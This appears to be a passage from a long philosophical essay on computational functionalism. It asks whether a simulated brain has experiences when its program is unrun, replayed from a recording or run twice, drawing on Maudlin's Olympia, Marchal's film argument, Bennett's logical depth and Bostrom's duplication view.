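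Other changes of description also alter the organization. Suppose two switches exchange settings at every tick. We can also describe the pair by the left switch's setting and a second value, which is 1 when the switches differ and 0 when they agree. The second value never changes, and the left switch flips at every tick if that value is 1 and stays put if it is 0. Both descriptions are correct for all four starting positions, but in the first, two parts exchange values, while in the second, one part stays fixed and controls whether the other changes. Chalmers would reject the new description because its second value has no region of its own, and Mallah would reject it because the switches that determine that value also determine the other one.

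In *Are mental states nonlocal?* (2020), the physicist Cristi Stoica imagines a cosmic computer that processes one bit at a time, taking thousands or perhaps millions of years for each. If only the changing bit mattered, a single bit would have to support happiness or sadness, which seems unlikely. So the bits that aren't changing probably matter too. But space stations that aren't part of the computer may also hold bits, and Stoica asks what selects the right bits and combines them into one experience. The problem also arises within one computer, because if any subset or combination of its bits can count, its run implements many other computations equally well.

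The weakest step is the assumption that something besides the bits' effects on one another must select them. We can test whether a station belongs to the computer by changing its bit and seeing whether the computer ever does anything different. This test excludes stations that nothing reads, but it doesn't help us choose between the two descriptions of the switches, because both involve the same pair.

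Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to determine what a system computes from its own behaviour, without an observer. They accept a way of dividing the system into states only if the division makes a causal difference within the system, which they test by intervening on the internal parts as well as the inputs. In an earlier version of their theory, they identified a state by the outputs it would give for every future series of inputs, which made a complete lookup table equivalent to the system whose answers it stored.

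Their example has two registers, x and y. At each step, x takes y's old value, and y becomes 1 if x's old value differs from the input and 0 otherwise. The output is x. If x starts at 0, y starts at 1 and the input is always 0, the output is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If we set y to 0 at the start instead, the output stays at 0. A device that plays back a recording of 0, 1, 0, 1 has no y, so we can't change its output in this way. A lookup table gives the right output for every series of inputs, but it has no y to set either, unless someone builds one in. According to Kanai and Ma, a rock matched to a mind fails for the same reason, and the moving storm would too.

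Kanai and Ma then prove that if experience depends on this kind of organization, any two systems with the same organization have the same experiences, even if one is a simulation. As they say, the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions, so the result depends on those. The definitions allow only "admissible" interventions, those that belong to the system's own physical organization, but Kanai and Ma have no general method for finding out which those are. Turning the dial on a rock, for example, has lawful effects. They could exclude the dial as idle, because they require every part that counts to be active in producing the system's current state. But the same requirement might exclude neurons that stay silent throughout an experience.

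Kanai and Ma also leave open which scale matters. A system can have several intrinsic organizations at different scales, and they allow that its real units might be combinations of hardware variables, like the value that records whether two switches differ. In integrated information theory, a rival account that ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, only the scale at which the system is most integrated counts. Kanai and Ma don't assume this, and accept that a system might have experiences at more than one scale at once.

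If it can, one computer running one simulation of your brain might have several sets of experiences. It would have them whether or not anyone interpreted the computer, contrary to what Searle and Lanier believe. But your own brain could too, for the same reason, and Lanier's swarm of overlapping minds would be hard to avoid.

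## Whether a program that has never been run has had experiences

Suppose a disk holds a program equivalent to your brain, and no computer has ever run it. A functionalist might say that the program has had no experiences, because experiences are events and none have happened yet. Another might say that it has them timelessly, because the program already determines every state that a run would pass through. A third might say that the question has no answer until somebody specifies a computer.

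The question has to specify a computer. At the second tick, the program 00100 leads to 10001 on the five-cell machine but to 10101 on a machine with a different rule. Lanier himself says in a footnote that code is inert if nobody can find the proper computer for it. Asking which experiences belong to a string of bits without naming a computer is like asking what "gift" means without naming a language, since it means a present in English and poison in German.

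Once we name the computer, we know which experiences a run would involve, but not whether any have occurred. The need to name a computer is also a problem for the view that the program has its experiences timelessly. If every possible computer counts, then every long enough string has every mind, whatever is on the disk. Even a blank disk would do, because the key that turns a string of zeros into your brain's program is that program itself. If only one computer counts, something has to single it out, such as the label on the disk or the kind of drive it came from, and it is hard to see why a label should affect what anyone feels. The problem doesn't arise for someone who ties experience to runs, because every run takes place on a particular computer.

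### Settled but not done

If the five-cell machine starts at 00100, it reaches 10001 at the second tick and then alternates between 01010 and 10001, so the row after a million ticks is 10001. This is true even if nobody ever builds the machine, because the rule and the starting row determine every later row. But if a piece of paper has only 00100 written on it, no row on the paper has changed, and 10001 isn't written there.

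Some people think that this difference doesn't matter to a mind. Their argument often uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway invented. Each cell is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Certain patterns in the grid work as Turing machines, so if a Turing machine can simulate a brain, the grid can too. We can replace the cells with people in an endless field, who raise or lower flags according to the rule and have no idea what they are simulating. The argument then goes:

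1. For any number of steps, there is a fact about which flags would be up after that many steps.
2. This fact holds whether or not the people carry out the steps, just as a distant digit of pi has a value that nobody has calculated.
3. If the people did carry out the steps, the experiences of the simulated brain would depend only on which flags were up at each step.
4. So the brain has those experiences whether or not anybody raises a flag.

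The conclusion doesn't follow. According to the third premise, the pattern of flags determines what the experiences would be like if the people carried out the steps. This doesn't imply that the experiences occur if nobody does. The rule also determines how many times each person would raise a flag in the first hour, but nobody's arm aches until they start. The conclusion requires the further premise that an experience, like a digit of pi and unlike an aching arm, doesn't depend on anyone carrying out the steps.

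Programmers distinguish between what a program would do if run and what it is doing now. In the 1960s and 1970s, computer scientists developed ways to prove what a program does without running it. It can be true that a program prints the square root of any number you give it, even if no machine has ever run it, because this describes what would happen if one did. But the program is printing a square root now only if a computer is running it. "This program feels pain" could be a claim about what would happen or about what is happening now. Some words for states of mind can be used in the first sense. People say that a woman is sad about her brother's death even while she is asleep, and in that sense we might call a stored program sad. But we wouldn't say that she is enjoying the taste of an orange while she sleeps without dreaming.

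Even if the future is as real as the present, that doesn't give experiences to a program that never runs. Many philosophers and physicists think the past, present and future are equally real, so that nothing becomes real by happening. The positions and motions of the Sun, Earth and Moon already settle that there will be a total solar eclipse in September 2081, and on this view that eclipse is as real as any past one. But the eclipse has a date and will darken particular towns, while a run of the program on the disk has no date or place if nobody ever runs it.

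Someone could still hold that experiences are abstract, like numbers, and have no dates. I know of no contradiction in this view, but anyone who accepts it can't say that the program *has had* experiences, because that would place them in the past. They also have to explain why our own experiences seem to come at particular times, and why an anaesthetic given at noon affects experiences five minutes later.

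### How much of a run can a computer skip?

Programmers' shortcuts give a less abstract reason to doubt that running a program matters. In a blog post, *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, the computer scientist John Regehr starts with a simulation of the Game of Life that contains self-aware beings. The simplest software applies the rule to every cell at every step, but more efficient software can skip large empty areas. The beings can't notice the difference, because their world follows the same rules either way.

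Regehr then considers Hashlife, a much more aggressive method. Nothing in the Game of Life can spread faster than one cell per step, so for a while the middle of a large square doesn't depend on anything outside the square. Hashlife works out what the middle will become, stores the answer, and looks it up whenever an identical square appears. It can move part of the grid forward many steps without working out the whole grid at each step in between. Two cells a hundred cells apart can be up to a hundred steps apart in time. He thinks the beings couldn't feel this either.

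Suppose we can prove that the simulated universe runs down to some dull final state. We could then replace the starting state with the final one and call the simulation finished. Regehr says this differs from Hashlife only in degree. He concludes that either Hashlife isn't a suitable way to simulate self-aware beings, or we may not need to run the simulation at all.

There are better places to stop than he suggests. Many different patterns in the Game of Life die out and leave an empty grid. If writing down the empty grid gave one pattern's inhabitants their experiences, it would do the same for the inhabitants of all the others, although their experiences were different. Likewise, in the five-cell machine, 00100 and 11111 both end up alternating between 01010 and 10001. So the final state can't contain the experiences. Hashlife, by contrast, applies the rule to every new kind of small square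 it encounters and builds its longer predictions from the results. It is harder to say whether any experiences occur when it looks up a stored answer, which is in effect a recording of an earlier run.

The test of whether the beings would notice is also unreliable. A compiler, the software that turns source code into object code, may remove any calculation that doesn't affect the program's output. If a simulated civilization is sealed off and the program prints nothing, a thorough compiler could correctly replace it with a program that does nothing, leaving no inhabitants to notice the change. One of the six explanations that Regehr lists for these puzzles is that compilers don't yet treat self-awareness as an effect they must preserve. Although his list also includes the possibility that souls come from God, functionalists should take the compiler explanation seriously. They think experience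 depends on how a system's parts affect one another, and a compiler that preserves only the output may remove those interactions.

Regehr prefers the explanation that every system we can describe mathematically already exists physically, so a simulation only lets us see beings who exist anyway. A commenter objects that this wouldn't tell us whether a particular simulation is self-aware. Likewise, if I punch you and ask whether it hurt, you don't answer my question by saying that all possible painful punches exist somewhere.

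Another commenter suggests that an event counts as simulated if the program gives us information about it, or if we could in theory retrieve that information. A program that jumped straight to the final state would then not simulate the events in between. The first condition is reasonable, but the second is too broad. We could in theory retrieve every event from the starting state by running the program, so the events would count as simulated even if the program were on a disk that no computer had read.

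### Bennett's logical depth

A third commenter says that some systems don't allow anyone to skip ahead. There is certainly no general shortcut for the Game of Life, because it can imitate any Turing machine, and a method that always predicted its final state would also solve the halting problem. The physicist and computer scientist Charles Bennett introduced a way to measure how much work lies between a short program and its result, which he called logical depth. One common version of the definition is:

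depth of x = running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most K(x) + s bits long

Here K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and s is a small allowance for extra length. If program length were unlimited, the fastest program would usually contain x and copy it out. Without the allowance, a string could seem deep merely because its shortest program was slow, even if a program one bit longer would print it quickly.

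A string of a million zeros isn't deep, because a short program can print it quickly, and neither is a string of a million coin tosses, because the shortest program for it more or less contains it. Bennett's example of something more valuable is a table of the daily positions of the Moon and planets for a hundred years. It contains hardly any more information than the equations and starting positions used to calculate it, but it saves its owner the calculation. A complete table of perfect chess moves would be a more extreme case, although nobody has proved that there's no quick way to produce it.

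The trace of the five-cell machine over a million ticks is shallow, because you can copy the pattern after seeing the first three rows. The trace of a brain's program over eighty years is probably much deeper relative to its length. If so, someone who has only the program has nearly all the information but lacks something that would take a great deal of work to get.

Depth makes the gap between a program and its trace precise, but it doesn't settle whether running the program matters to experience. A string has the same depth whether or not anyone has ever done the work, so someone who thinks that experiences are timeless can accept everything Bennett proved. Depth also doesn't measure experience. Factoring an enormous number may take longer than simulating a minute of your life, and presumably nobody feels anything as a result.

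### A larger program is still a program

Lanier responds to the objection that the storm in his rain essay is only a passive program. He finds a computer that reads a larger storm as both your brain and a computer to run it, and then says that "the raindrops are doing the computation".

But adding a description of the computer only makes the program larger. Suppose you save a description of a Macintosh on the same disk as your tax software. If a computer runs this larger program, it will imitate a Macintosh doing your taxes. Until then, the disk does no more than it did before. Adding descriptions of the power supply and of a finger pressing the switch wouldn't change that. The same is true of the larger storm, which may be why Lanier goes straight on to measure the rain's motion.

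Lanier defends the passive program more directly in the meteor essay, where he writes that "a program can't tell if it's being read" and infers that the program should exist just as well if its computer is only hypothetical. A program on a disk can't tell that no computer is reading it, but that's because it can't tell anything. You can't tell when you are under a general anaesthetic either, and it doesn't follow that being under one is the same as being awake.

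The claim seems more plausible than it is because it resembles a true one, that a running program often can't detect which computer is running it. If a Macintosh imitates an older machine perfectly, the older machine's software will behave exactly as it always did, and the same goes for Regehr's beings and Hashlife. This shows only that different runs can be alike from the inside. It gives us no reason to think that a program that isn't run experiences anything. If a program's first instruction is to print "I am running", the message will always be correct, because it appears only when the program runs.

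### Einstein's brain as a book

Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain" (1981) helps show what running a program adds. The Tortoise tells Achilles about a book that records Einstein's brain as it was when he died. It has a page for each neuron, with numbers that determine when the neuron fires, how it affects other neurons, and how the numbers change afterwards. To talk to Einstein, you convert your words into the firing of neurons in his hearing system, follow the effects from page to page until you reach the neurons that control his mouth, and convert their firing into speech. The Tortoise encourages Achilles to think of this as a real conversation with Einstein.

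In our terms, the book is a program, and you and the instructions are the computer. You needn't understand any of it, and Einstein wouldn't feel your boredom. At a minute a page, going through a hundred billion pages once would take about 190,000 years, and a second of Einstein's thought would need many passes. A functionalist who thinks speed is irrelevant should say that Einstein would notice nothing unusual.

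Anyone working through the Einstein book would have to take breaks. If experience is a process, it seems that Einstein stops experiencing things during each break and continues afterwards without noticing a gap. A break can be as long as we like, but it belongs to a run only because somebody worked on the book before and after it. How finely we count the breaks is a matter of convention, as it is when we say how long a calculation took, but a book that nobody has opened has no periods of work to count. So even if a thousand-year break does no harm, it doesn't follow that Einstein would have experiences if nobody ever opened the book.

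A more serious problem is deciding how much work makes an experience. If you adjust one number on one page and then give up forever, it's hard to believe that anyone felt anything. A human experience seems to last a fraction of a second, and a great many neurons fire in that time. So we should expect even the briefest experience to need many steps, and there may be no exact number at which it begins. This vagueness would be a problem for a theory on which every step had its own small share of experience, but it doesn't affect the unopened book, where the number of steps is zero.

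The book also shows a gap in the claim that a program settles every later state, because what Einstein thinks next depends on what you say to him. Asking about violins will change the numbers on the pages differently from asking about Princeton. The book settles only what would happen for each possible series of questions. Someone who thinks the book has its experiences timelessly must either say that it has all the possible conversations, most of which are incompatible with one another, or explain what selects one. They can avoid this choice by using a program that contains its own surroundings and receives no input, but a copy of your brain alone isn't such a program.

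Even people who think that pen and paper could do what a brain does usually assume that somebody does the writing. Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, claims to prove that a brain working by classical physics can do no more to produce experience than the process of writing out a certain sequence of digits. Salom takes this as a reason to look to quantum mechanics for an explanation. But the comparison is between two processes, so it doesn't support the claim that a program that has never been run has had experiences. The argument also applies to any method of printing the digits, which seems to include copying them from a list. A functionalist can object to this, because when you copy a list, no digit depends on the ones before it.

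### Memories of things that may not have happened

Suppose somebody runs the program on the disk for the first time, and the simulated person immediately says they remember breaking an arm at the age of nine. If a program has to run to have experiences, this one had none before that run, and it is unclear whether anyone had the experience it remembers.

Suppose a program that has never been run contains a memory of breaking an arm. Whether anyone had that experience depends on where the program came from. If it is a scan of your brain, you had the experience and the program didn't, although a person simulated by running it may be entitled to say "I broke my arm" if a copy of you counts as you. You also had the experience if someone found the program by comparing candidates with your brain. If someone found it by luck, perhaps nobody ever had the experience, because the memory is no more connected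 to the past than those of Swampman, the imaginary duplicate of a man formed by chance.

The program could also be a saved file from an earlier simulation. In that case, somebody may have had the experience as software, in a run that finished before anyone wrote this disk. No computer would have read the disk, but it would be misleading to say that the program came from nowhere.

We can't tell these histories apart by examining the program. In the five-cell machine, the rule and the row 01010 determine every later row but not the previous one, which could have been 00100 or 10001. The run could also have started at 01010. The row 00100 is an exception, because no row leads to it, so a machine that shows it must have just started. A program equivalent to an adult's brain looks like a row from the middle of a run, whether or not any earlier part was run.

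Bertrand Russell made a similar point about the whole world in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He wrote that it is logically possible that the world came into existence five minutes ago, exactly as it then was, with people who "remembered" a past that never happened. Russell didn't believe this, and called it "logically tenable, but uninteresting". He wanted to show that remembering happens in the present and doesn't logically require that the remembered event occurred.

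The hypothesis is uninteresting when applied to us, because we have no evidence for it and could never get any. It's a practical question for a simulated person, though, and people outside the simulation may know the answer. They can check whether the laboratory scanned anyone or a writer made up the memories. If a computer runs the program for one second and then stops, a functionalist should say that there has been one second of experience, or at most a few brief experiences, even if the simulated person may seem to have lived for forty years before then.

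Logical depth gives us some evidence without the laboratory's records. Bennett proved that no quick process can turn a shallow string into a deep one, except with very small probability if the process involves chance. If a program full of detailed and consistent memories is deep, then a long process almost certainly produced it, rather than a lucky accident. But depth doesn't show that anybody lived through the events, because the long process could have been evolution followed by a life, or a great deal of careful invention. A writer could invent a convincing memory of a broken arm without having experienced the injury, though they might have to imagine it in some detail.

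Experiences can also occur without leaving any memories. Regehr describes a technique called Time Warp, which lets the processors in a large simulation run ahead of one another. If a message then arrives that should have affected an earlier moment, the software returns to a saved state and runs that part again. A simulated being could suffer the same painful injury more than once, or die and later be alive again. After the last run, it would remember only one version of events. This is the reverse of Russell's case, in which people remember a past that never happened. If experience is a process, the extra injuries hurt as much as the one the being remembers, even though the final state of the simulation contains no sign of them.

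## Whether replaying a recorded simulation adds experience

Time Warp repeats part of a run because a late message has changed what should happen. In the meteor essay, Lanier asks about a repeat in which nothing changes. He imagines an ordinary program that simulates your brain, other people's brains and your surroundings, so that you all have many experiences together. A computer runs the program and records everything that happens, storing the record on the same disk as the program. Somebody then takes the disk out.

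Lanier asks whether the version of you on the disk is still having experiences, since all the information is there. He doesn't see what a second run could add, because the experiences are already recorded and he thinks the processor "can do no new computation". He thinks copying the disk would accomplish as much as running your brain again. According to a footnote, his opponents suddenly renounce functionalism at this point.

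Running a simulation a second time gives no new results, but the processor still applies the program's rule at every step, as it did the first time. Similarly, a pupil who works through the same long division twice has done two divisions. Replaying a recording is like copying out the answer, which doesn't add a third division.

### Four cases

We need to separate four cases: the first run, a second full run, a playback of the trace, and the trace lying unread. In a playback, a device loads the recorded states into memory one after another without working any of them out. For the five-cell machine, all four cases involve the rows 00100, 01010 and 10001. The difference appears if we change the first row to 01000:

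| Case | Next row after 00100 | Next row after 01000 |
|---|---|---|
| **First run** | 01010 | 10100 |
| **Second run** | 01010 | 10100 |
| **Playback** | 01010 | 01010 |
| **Unread trace** | 01010 | 01010 |

Applied to 01000, the rule gives 10100 because the first and third cells each have one neighbour that is on. The playback device loads 01010 whatever the cells show. If the trace is on paper, replacing the first row with 01000 doesn't change the row below it.

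The forum post *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* considers similar cases involving a mind and its surroundings in a three-dimensional version of the Game of Life. The author is tentatively willing to say that the mind is conscious during playback, because the computer's memory goes through the same states for the same lengths of time. But a hard disk also holds the bits, so it is unclear why they need to be loaded into memory. And if one unread disk is enough, then storing each frame on its own disk, with the disks in different galaxies, should be enough too. The author stops believing that the mind is conscious when the disk is unread, but can't explain why.

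A better place to stop is between the second run and the playback, because each state in a run produces the next, while the frames in a playback have no effect on one another. Moving those frames to different galaxies therefore breaks no connection between them. The author worries that we could also record every transistor while the computer applies the rule, and play that back on a larger machine. But this would only be a more detailed recording, in which no transistor switches any other.

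Neuroscientists have discussed the same experiment with a living brain. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine recording the firing of every neuron during an experience and playing it back into the same neurons. *Does neural computation feel like something?* describes a version in which a woman presses a button when she sees a green light, and the recording runs from the light coming on to the button press. Nobody can yet do this with large numbers of human neurons, so that paper simulates it with a very simple artificial brain.

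If experience depends only on which neurons fire and when, the woman will see green again during the playback, even in a dark room. Asking her wouldn't settle whether she does. The recording will make her finger press the button, and if the firing also leaves a memory, she will say afterwards that she saw green, even if she experienced nothing.

### Connections that a run doesn't use

Running a simulation and replaying a recording of it may seem to differ only in what would have happened if someone had changed the starting state. Since nobody changed it, it is hard to see how that difference could matter to an experience.

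The run and the playback also differ in what causes each cell to come on. In the run from 00100, the second cell comes on because the third cell is on, whereas in the playback it comes on because the recording has a 1 in that place. We can find out which is happening by changing the starting pattern.

A harder case is a connection that the run never uses. During the two ticks from 00100 to 10001, the first cell is off both times the second cell reads it. If we cut the wire from the first cell to the second, so that the second cell always reads the first as 0, the machine still goes through the same three rows. But if we start it at 10000, it now gives 00000 instead of 01000. Here the cut and uncut machines do seem to differ only in what they would have done from a different starting row.

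A brain also has many connections that carry no signals during a given experience. It is hard to believe that cutting one of them would stop a toothache if every neuron kept firing as before. Yet cutting it would change which computation the brain carries out, at least if the counterfactual condition covers every possible state.

### Maudlin's Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, turned this difficulty into an argument against computational theories of consciousness. He claims that the following three statements can't all be true:

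- **Sufficiency:** For any experience, there is a program, a starting tape and a series of steps such that any machine going through those steps, in accordance with the program, has the experience.
- **Necessity:** Nothing has an experience unless it is carrying out some nontrivial computation.
- **Supervenience:** Two systems with exactly the same physical activity over some period have the same experiences during it. An object that does nothing and affects nothing can't make a difference.

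To show the conflict, Maudlin looks for the laziest machine that could be conscious. He builds it in five stages:

1. Start with Klara, a Turing machine whose run on a certain tape produces, say, a toothache. Klara can be made of anything, and Maudlin imagines clockwork that may be as big as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0.
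2. Rearrange the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them. If Klara returns to a trough, put another one at that point in the row and connect the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same bit.
3. Replace Klara with an arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying troughs exactly as Klara did. The arm is a playback device, since it does the same thing whatever the troughs contain.
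4. Put a float in each trough, with a latch that holds it at the level Klara found there. The arm releases each latch as it arrives. If the level is the same as before, the float doesn't move.
5. Attach each float by a slack chain to a spare copy of Klara, stopped at the corresponding step by a block of wood between its gears. If the level is different, the float moves and pulls out the block. The spare copy then takes over and the arm stops.

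Maudlin calls the finished machine Olympia, after the mechanical woman in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*. Olympia gives the right response to every possible tape, so it meets the counterfactual condition. On the original tape, though, none of the floats or gears in the spare copies move.

We could do the same with the five-cell machine. A playback device shows the three recorded rows, while sensors compare the lamps with the recording. If the two differ, a spare five-cell machine takes over, starting from the row the lamps show. This device correctly follows 01000 with 10100, and it would pass the test for the other starting rows too.

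The three principles lead to a contradiction. Sufficiency implies that Olympia has a toothache when it runs on the original tape. Without the spare copies, only the arm and floats are left, and they carry out no interesting computation, so necessity implies that there is no toothache. But the physical activity is the same in both cases, so supervenience implies that the experiences are the same too.

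Maudlin also describes two smaller changes, in case removing so much clockwork would disturb the arm. In one, a thin piece of metal hangs between the gears of each spare copy without touching them, so the copy would jam if anything released it. In the other, the chains rust until they would break if a float pulled them. Either change stops Olympia from running the program, so the toothache should vanish, even though the arm moves exactly as before.

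A computationalist could answer that if two machines would behave differently under other conditions, their physical activity must already differ. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball table. If we remove pins that the ball never touches, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, although another ball might now go somewhere else.

Maudlin rejects the claim that running the right program is enough for consciousness. He still accepts that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, but he thinks the actual pattern of causes may matter as well as the program. His argument is therefore strong against anyone who counts Olympia as running Klara's program, but much weaker against a functionalist who requires the machine's states to produce one another.

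### Marchal's film

The logician Bruno Marchal had published a related argument in French in 1988. As *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish, 2016) retells it, an artificial brain consists of units in a glass plate that signal to one another with light. A camera films the brain during an experience. Marchal then cuts the connections between units and projects the film onto the plate, so that the projector's light sets off each unit at the right moment.

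The units go through the same states as before, but they no longer affect one another. Marchal argues that the plate now has no role, so we can take it away. The light from the projector then has no role either, so we can switch it off. This leaves only a strip of film moving through a projector. Since motion is relative, this is no different from an observer moving past a stationary film. If consciousness depended on physical activity, then whether somebody was conscious would depend on whether an observer was moving, which is absurd.

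Maudlin keeps the link between experience and physical activity and rejects the computational theory, whereas Marchal keeps the theory and denies that experience depends on the physical activity at a particular time and place. In the mailing-list discussion *The MGA revisited* (LizR, 2015), Stathis Papaioannou describes these as the two ways to resolve the conflict and says that Marchal's is less common.

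Neither response seems necessary for the film. A functionalist can say that the experience ends when Marchal cuts the connections. Someone who thinks only the firing matters can say that it ends when he removes the plate, because that removes the units that were firing. Marchal treats the plate as irrelevant because it has no effects, but its units are still active, unlike Maudlin's motionless spare copies, so Marchal needs a stronger premise than Maudlin does.

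### Whether Olympia computes

One reply to Maudlin is that Olympia doesn't run the program on the original tape, whatever we attach to it. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that the input to a computation must be an active cause of what the machine does. The water levels in Olympia's troughs don't guide the arm, so they fail this test. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and actual computations.

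Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, gives a more general account. He proposes that the activity of computing depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, and he explains these changes by the material's dispositions. A disposition differs slightly from a fact about what would happen. For example, a wine glass in thick padding is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if you dropped it.

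We should therefore look at the dispositions Olympia exercises. When Klara runs, its gears exercise their dispositions to turn one another. When Olympia runs on the original tape, the arm exercises its disposition to fill and empty troughs in a fixed order, and the gears of the spare copies exercise none of theirs. Rusty chains and extra bits of metal don't change this. Olympia has no toothache with or without them, and the contradiction disappears.

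This seems the best reply to Maudlin, but it doesn't settle whether inactive parts exercise dispositions. One example is the wire between the first two of the five cells when the second reads 0 from the first. If the wire exercises a disposition then, cutting it might matter even in a run where it never carries a 1. Campero and colleagues point out that integrated information theory counts inactive elements, and that an artificial neuron that doesn't fire still carries information. A silent neuron with a working connection can signal to the next neuron that nothing has happened. Maudlin's spare copies are different, because the arm doesn't respond to their inactivity.

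Mallah argues in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) that if we disconnect the machinery a computer would need for other inputs, it no longer carries out the original computation but may carry out another that is sufficient for consciousness. For that, the system must check at every step whether it has gone off course, which a system that replays a movie doesn't do. But checking alone can't be enough. Olympia's floats check every trough, but they compare its level with a recorded answer instead of computing the answer.

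Others deny that the spare copies are idle. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that could physically happen does happen in some branch of reality. Standish argues that errors or different inputs would therefore start the spare copies in other branches. But those events affect the arm in our branch no more than the motionless gears do. If they matter to Olympia's toothache here, we need an explanation of how.

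### Accepting that a recording is conscious

One can also accept that a playback is conscious. In the discussion that LizR started, Bruce Kellett says that only the states matter, not how fast they follow one another or whether they change at all. Any sense of time passing could be part of each state. Another contributor, Brent, objects that a recorded mind isn't conscious in our world because it has nothing here to be conscious of. He thinks the recording would have to include a world too. Lanier's disk already includes one, since he records everyone's surroundings.

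The forum post *The conscious tape* presents a dilemma. If consciousness is the output of a computation, we could write that output on a tape, and the tape would be conscious. If consciousness is the process of computing, then one way of getting an output involves consciousness and another way of getting the same output doesn't. In the post's view, no computational analysis would find such a difference.

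The second half of this dilemma isn't much of a problem. Programmers routinely distinguish between methods that give the same output. Bubble sort and merge sort both put a list in order, but they make different comparisons. A functionalist can say that experience depends on the method without treating experience as an extra output.

One commenter on the post would rather accept that the tape is conscious, provided that it records the machine's whole history. The commenter argues that the tape and the machine have the same structure because we would interpret both in the same way to find a thought. But a trace has less structure than a machine. The rows 00100, 01010 and 10001 fit both the original five-cell machine and the one with a cut wire. In a simpler example from Standish, a program that combines two values with "and" goes through the same states as one that uses "or" if the values are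 equal, so we can't tell from the trace which program ran.

Lanier's disk includes the program, so a reader could find out which rule the computer followed, but storing the rule there doesn't make one recorded state depend on another.

Another commenter denies that the tape is conscious but accepts that a machine replaying it would be. This is hard to defend, because replaying the tape puts the states in temporal order without restoring any of the connections between them. Someone who accepts that even an unread tape is conscious avoids that problem, but must say whether a recorded toothache lasts as long as the tape does and whether every backup copy adds another toothache.

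### When a second run is a second experience

A second full run has all the connections the first had, so a functionalist should say it involves the same kind of experience. It doesn't follow that there is more experience in total. In *Quantity of Experience*, Bostrom (2006) uses "Duplication" for the view that there would be two experiences and "Unification" for the view that there would be only one. He mainly discusses identical brains existing at the same time, but his arguments also apply to runs at different times.

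According to Unification, copying a brain in severe pain wouldn't add any pain, so the pain would be no reason to object to making the copy. Bostrom finds this implausible. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere by chance. If identical experiences counted only once, nobody could cause any pain, because the same pain would exist anyway. Your brain might even stop producing experiences tonight because it had entered a series of states that another brain went through millions of years ago.

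His other argument is about evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly read 3.1 degrees. We can still trust our measurement, because far more observers will read 2.7 if that is the true temperature. According to Unification, however, observers with identical experiences share one experience. There are presumably as many possible experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, so the correct reading would no longer be more common.

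The argument about evidence isn't decisive, because a supporter of Unification could count brains instead of experiences when weighing evidence. The supporter would have more trouble explaining why hurting someone matters if it adds no pain. Bostrom suggests that these practical consequences may be part of what it means to say there are two experiences. If he is right, running Lanier's society again adds experience.

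We still need to know what counts as two runs. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires, each divided lengthwise by an imaginary plane that no current crosses. He then puts a thin sheet of insulation along each plane, does the same for every other component, and pulls the halves apart, which leaves two computers running the same program. He thinks the second stream of experience begins when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond to different inputs.

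This brings back Maudlin's problem. The insulation is supposed to double the amount of experience, yet it blocks nothing in the actual run because no current was crossing the plane. It is much like the piece of metal that hangs between Klara's gears. Campero and colleagues ask whether the insulation is needed, since the two halves already contain the right pattern. Bostrom answers with Klein's account, on which the two halves of a wire don't have separate dispositions until something insulates them. That is debatable, because half a copper wire seems able to conduct electricity.

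*Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) raises the question of whether a computer that does every calculation twice for reliability should count as two observers. On Bostrom's view, it depends on how long the two calculations stay separate. If the computer combines the results after every logic gate, it duplicates only single operations, which are too simple to support an experience. If it completes two long runs and compares them at the end, there are two streams of experience. If the calculations stay separate for an intermediate length of time, the computer might duplicate only part of a stream.

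Bostrom also considers a run in which some gates fail but happen to give the right outputs anyway. Using Klein's account, he says the computer has only imitated the computation, even though its states are all correct. A playback is similar, except that the recording guarantees the correct states.

But the gates could follow their rules with some probability, such as 99 per cent. If we lower the probability gradually, there is no obvious point at which a run where every gate happens to follow its rules stops being a real computation. Bostrom suggests that such a run might contain a fraction of an experience, for example 0.85 of one, without the experience feeling any fainter. It's difficult to know what that would mean, and he allows that we could instead say it is indeterminate whether the computation took place.

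Hashlife, which looks up stored answers for parts of the Game of Life, mixes running with playback in another way. If each answer covers only a small square for a few steps, the lookups replace pieces of the calculation too small to support an experience. The squares still affect one another, because each lookup depends on the results of earlier ones, so a functionalist can count the whole process as a run. But if a single stored answer covers a person's entire body and surroundings for an hour, looking it up again only plays back that hour.

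## Whether running a program matters if every computation exists

Lanier argued that computational functionalism implies that minds are everywhere, a result he considered absurd enough to make people give up the theory. The roboticist Hans Moravec accepts the result. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), he goes further and argues that every possible world is as real to its inhabitants as ours is to us, and that a computer running a simulation only lets outsiders see one of these worlds. If he is right, whether a simulation is run, played back or left unread on a disk matters only to people outside it.

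### From a lookup table to Plato

Moravec starts with a weather simulation, which is a series of numbers that a second program turns into pictures of clouds. He calls this an interpretation, which maps the machine's states to views that mean something to an observer. A huge lookup table with a picture for every state would do the same job, and such a table could pair any series of states with any series of views. The states could be the ticks of a clock, each matched to a page of a book about some other world. Moravec adds that even the clock is unnecessary, because you can read the book at any pace.

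Moravec accepts every mathematically possible decoding, including one under which the jostling atoms of a rock count as a self-aware mind. Most people would want to exclude decodings that are hopelessly difficult, but he sees "no obvious cutoff point", since a faster computer or new mathematics might later make a difficult decoding easy.

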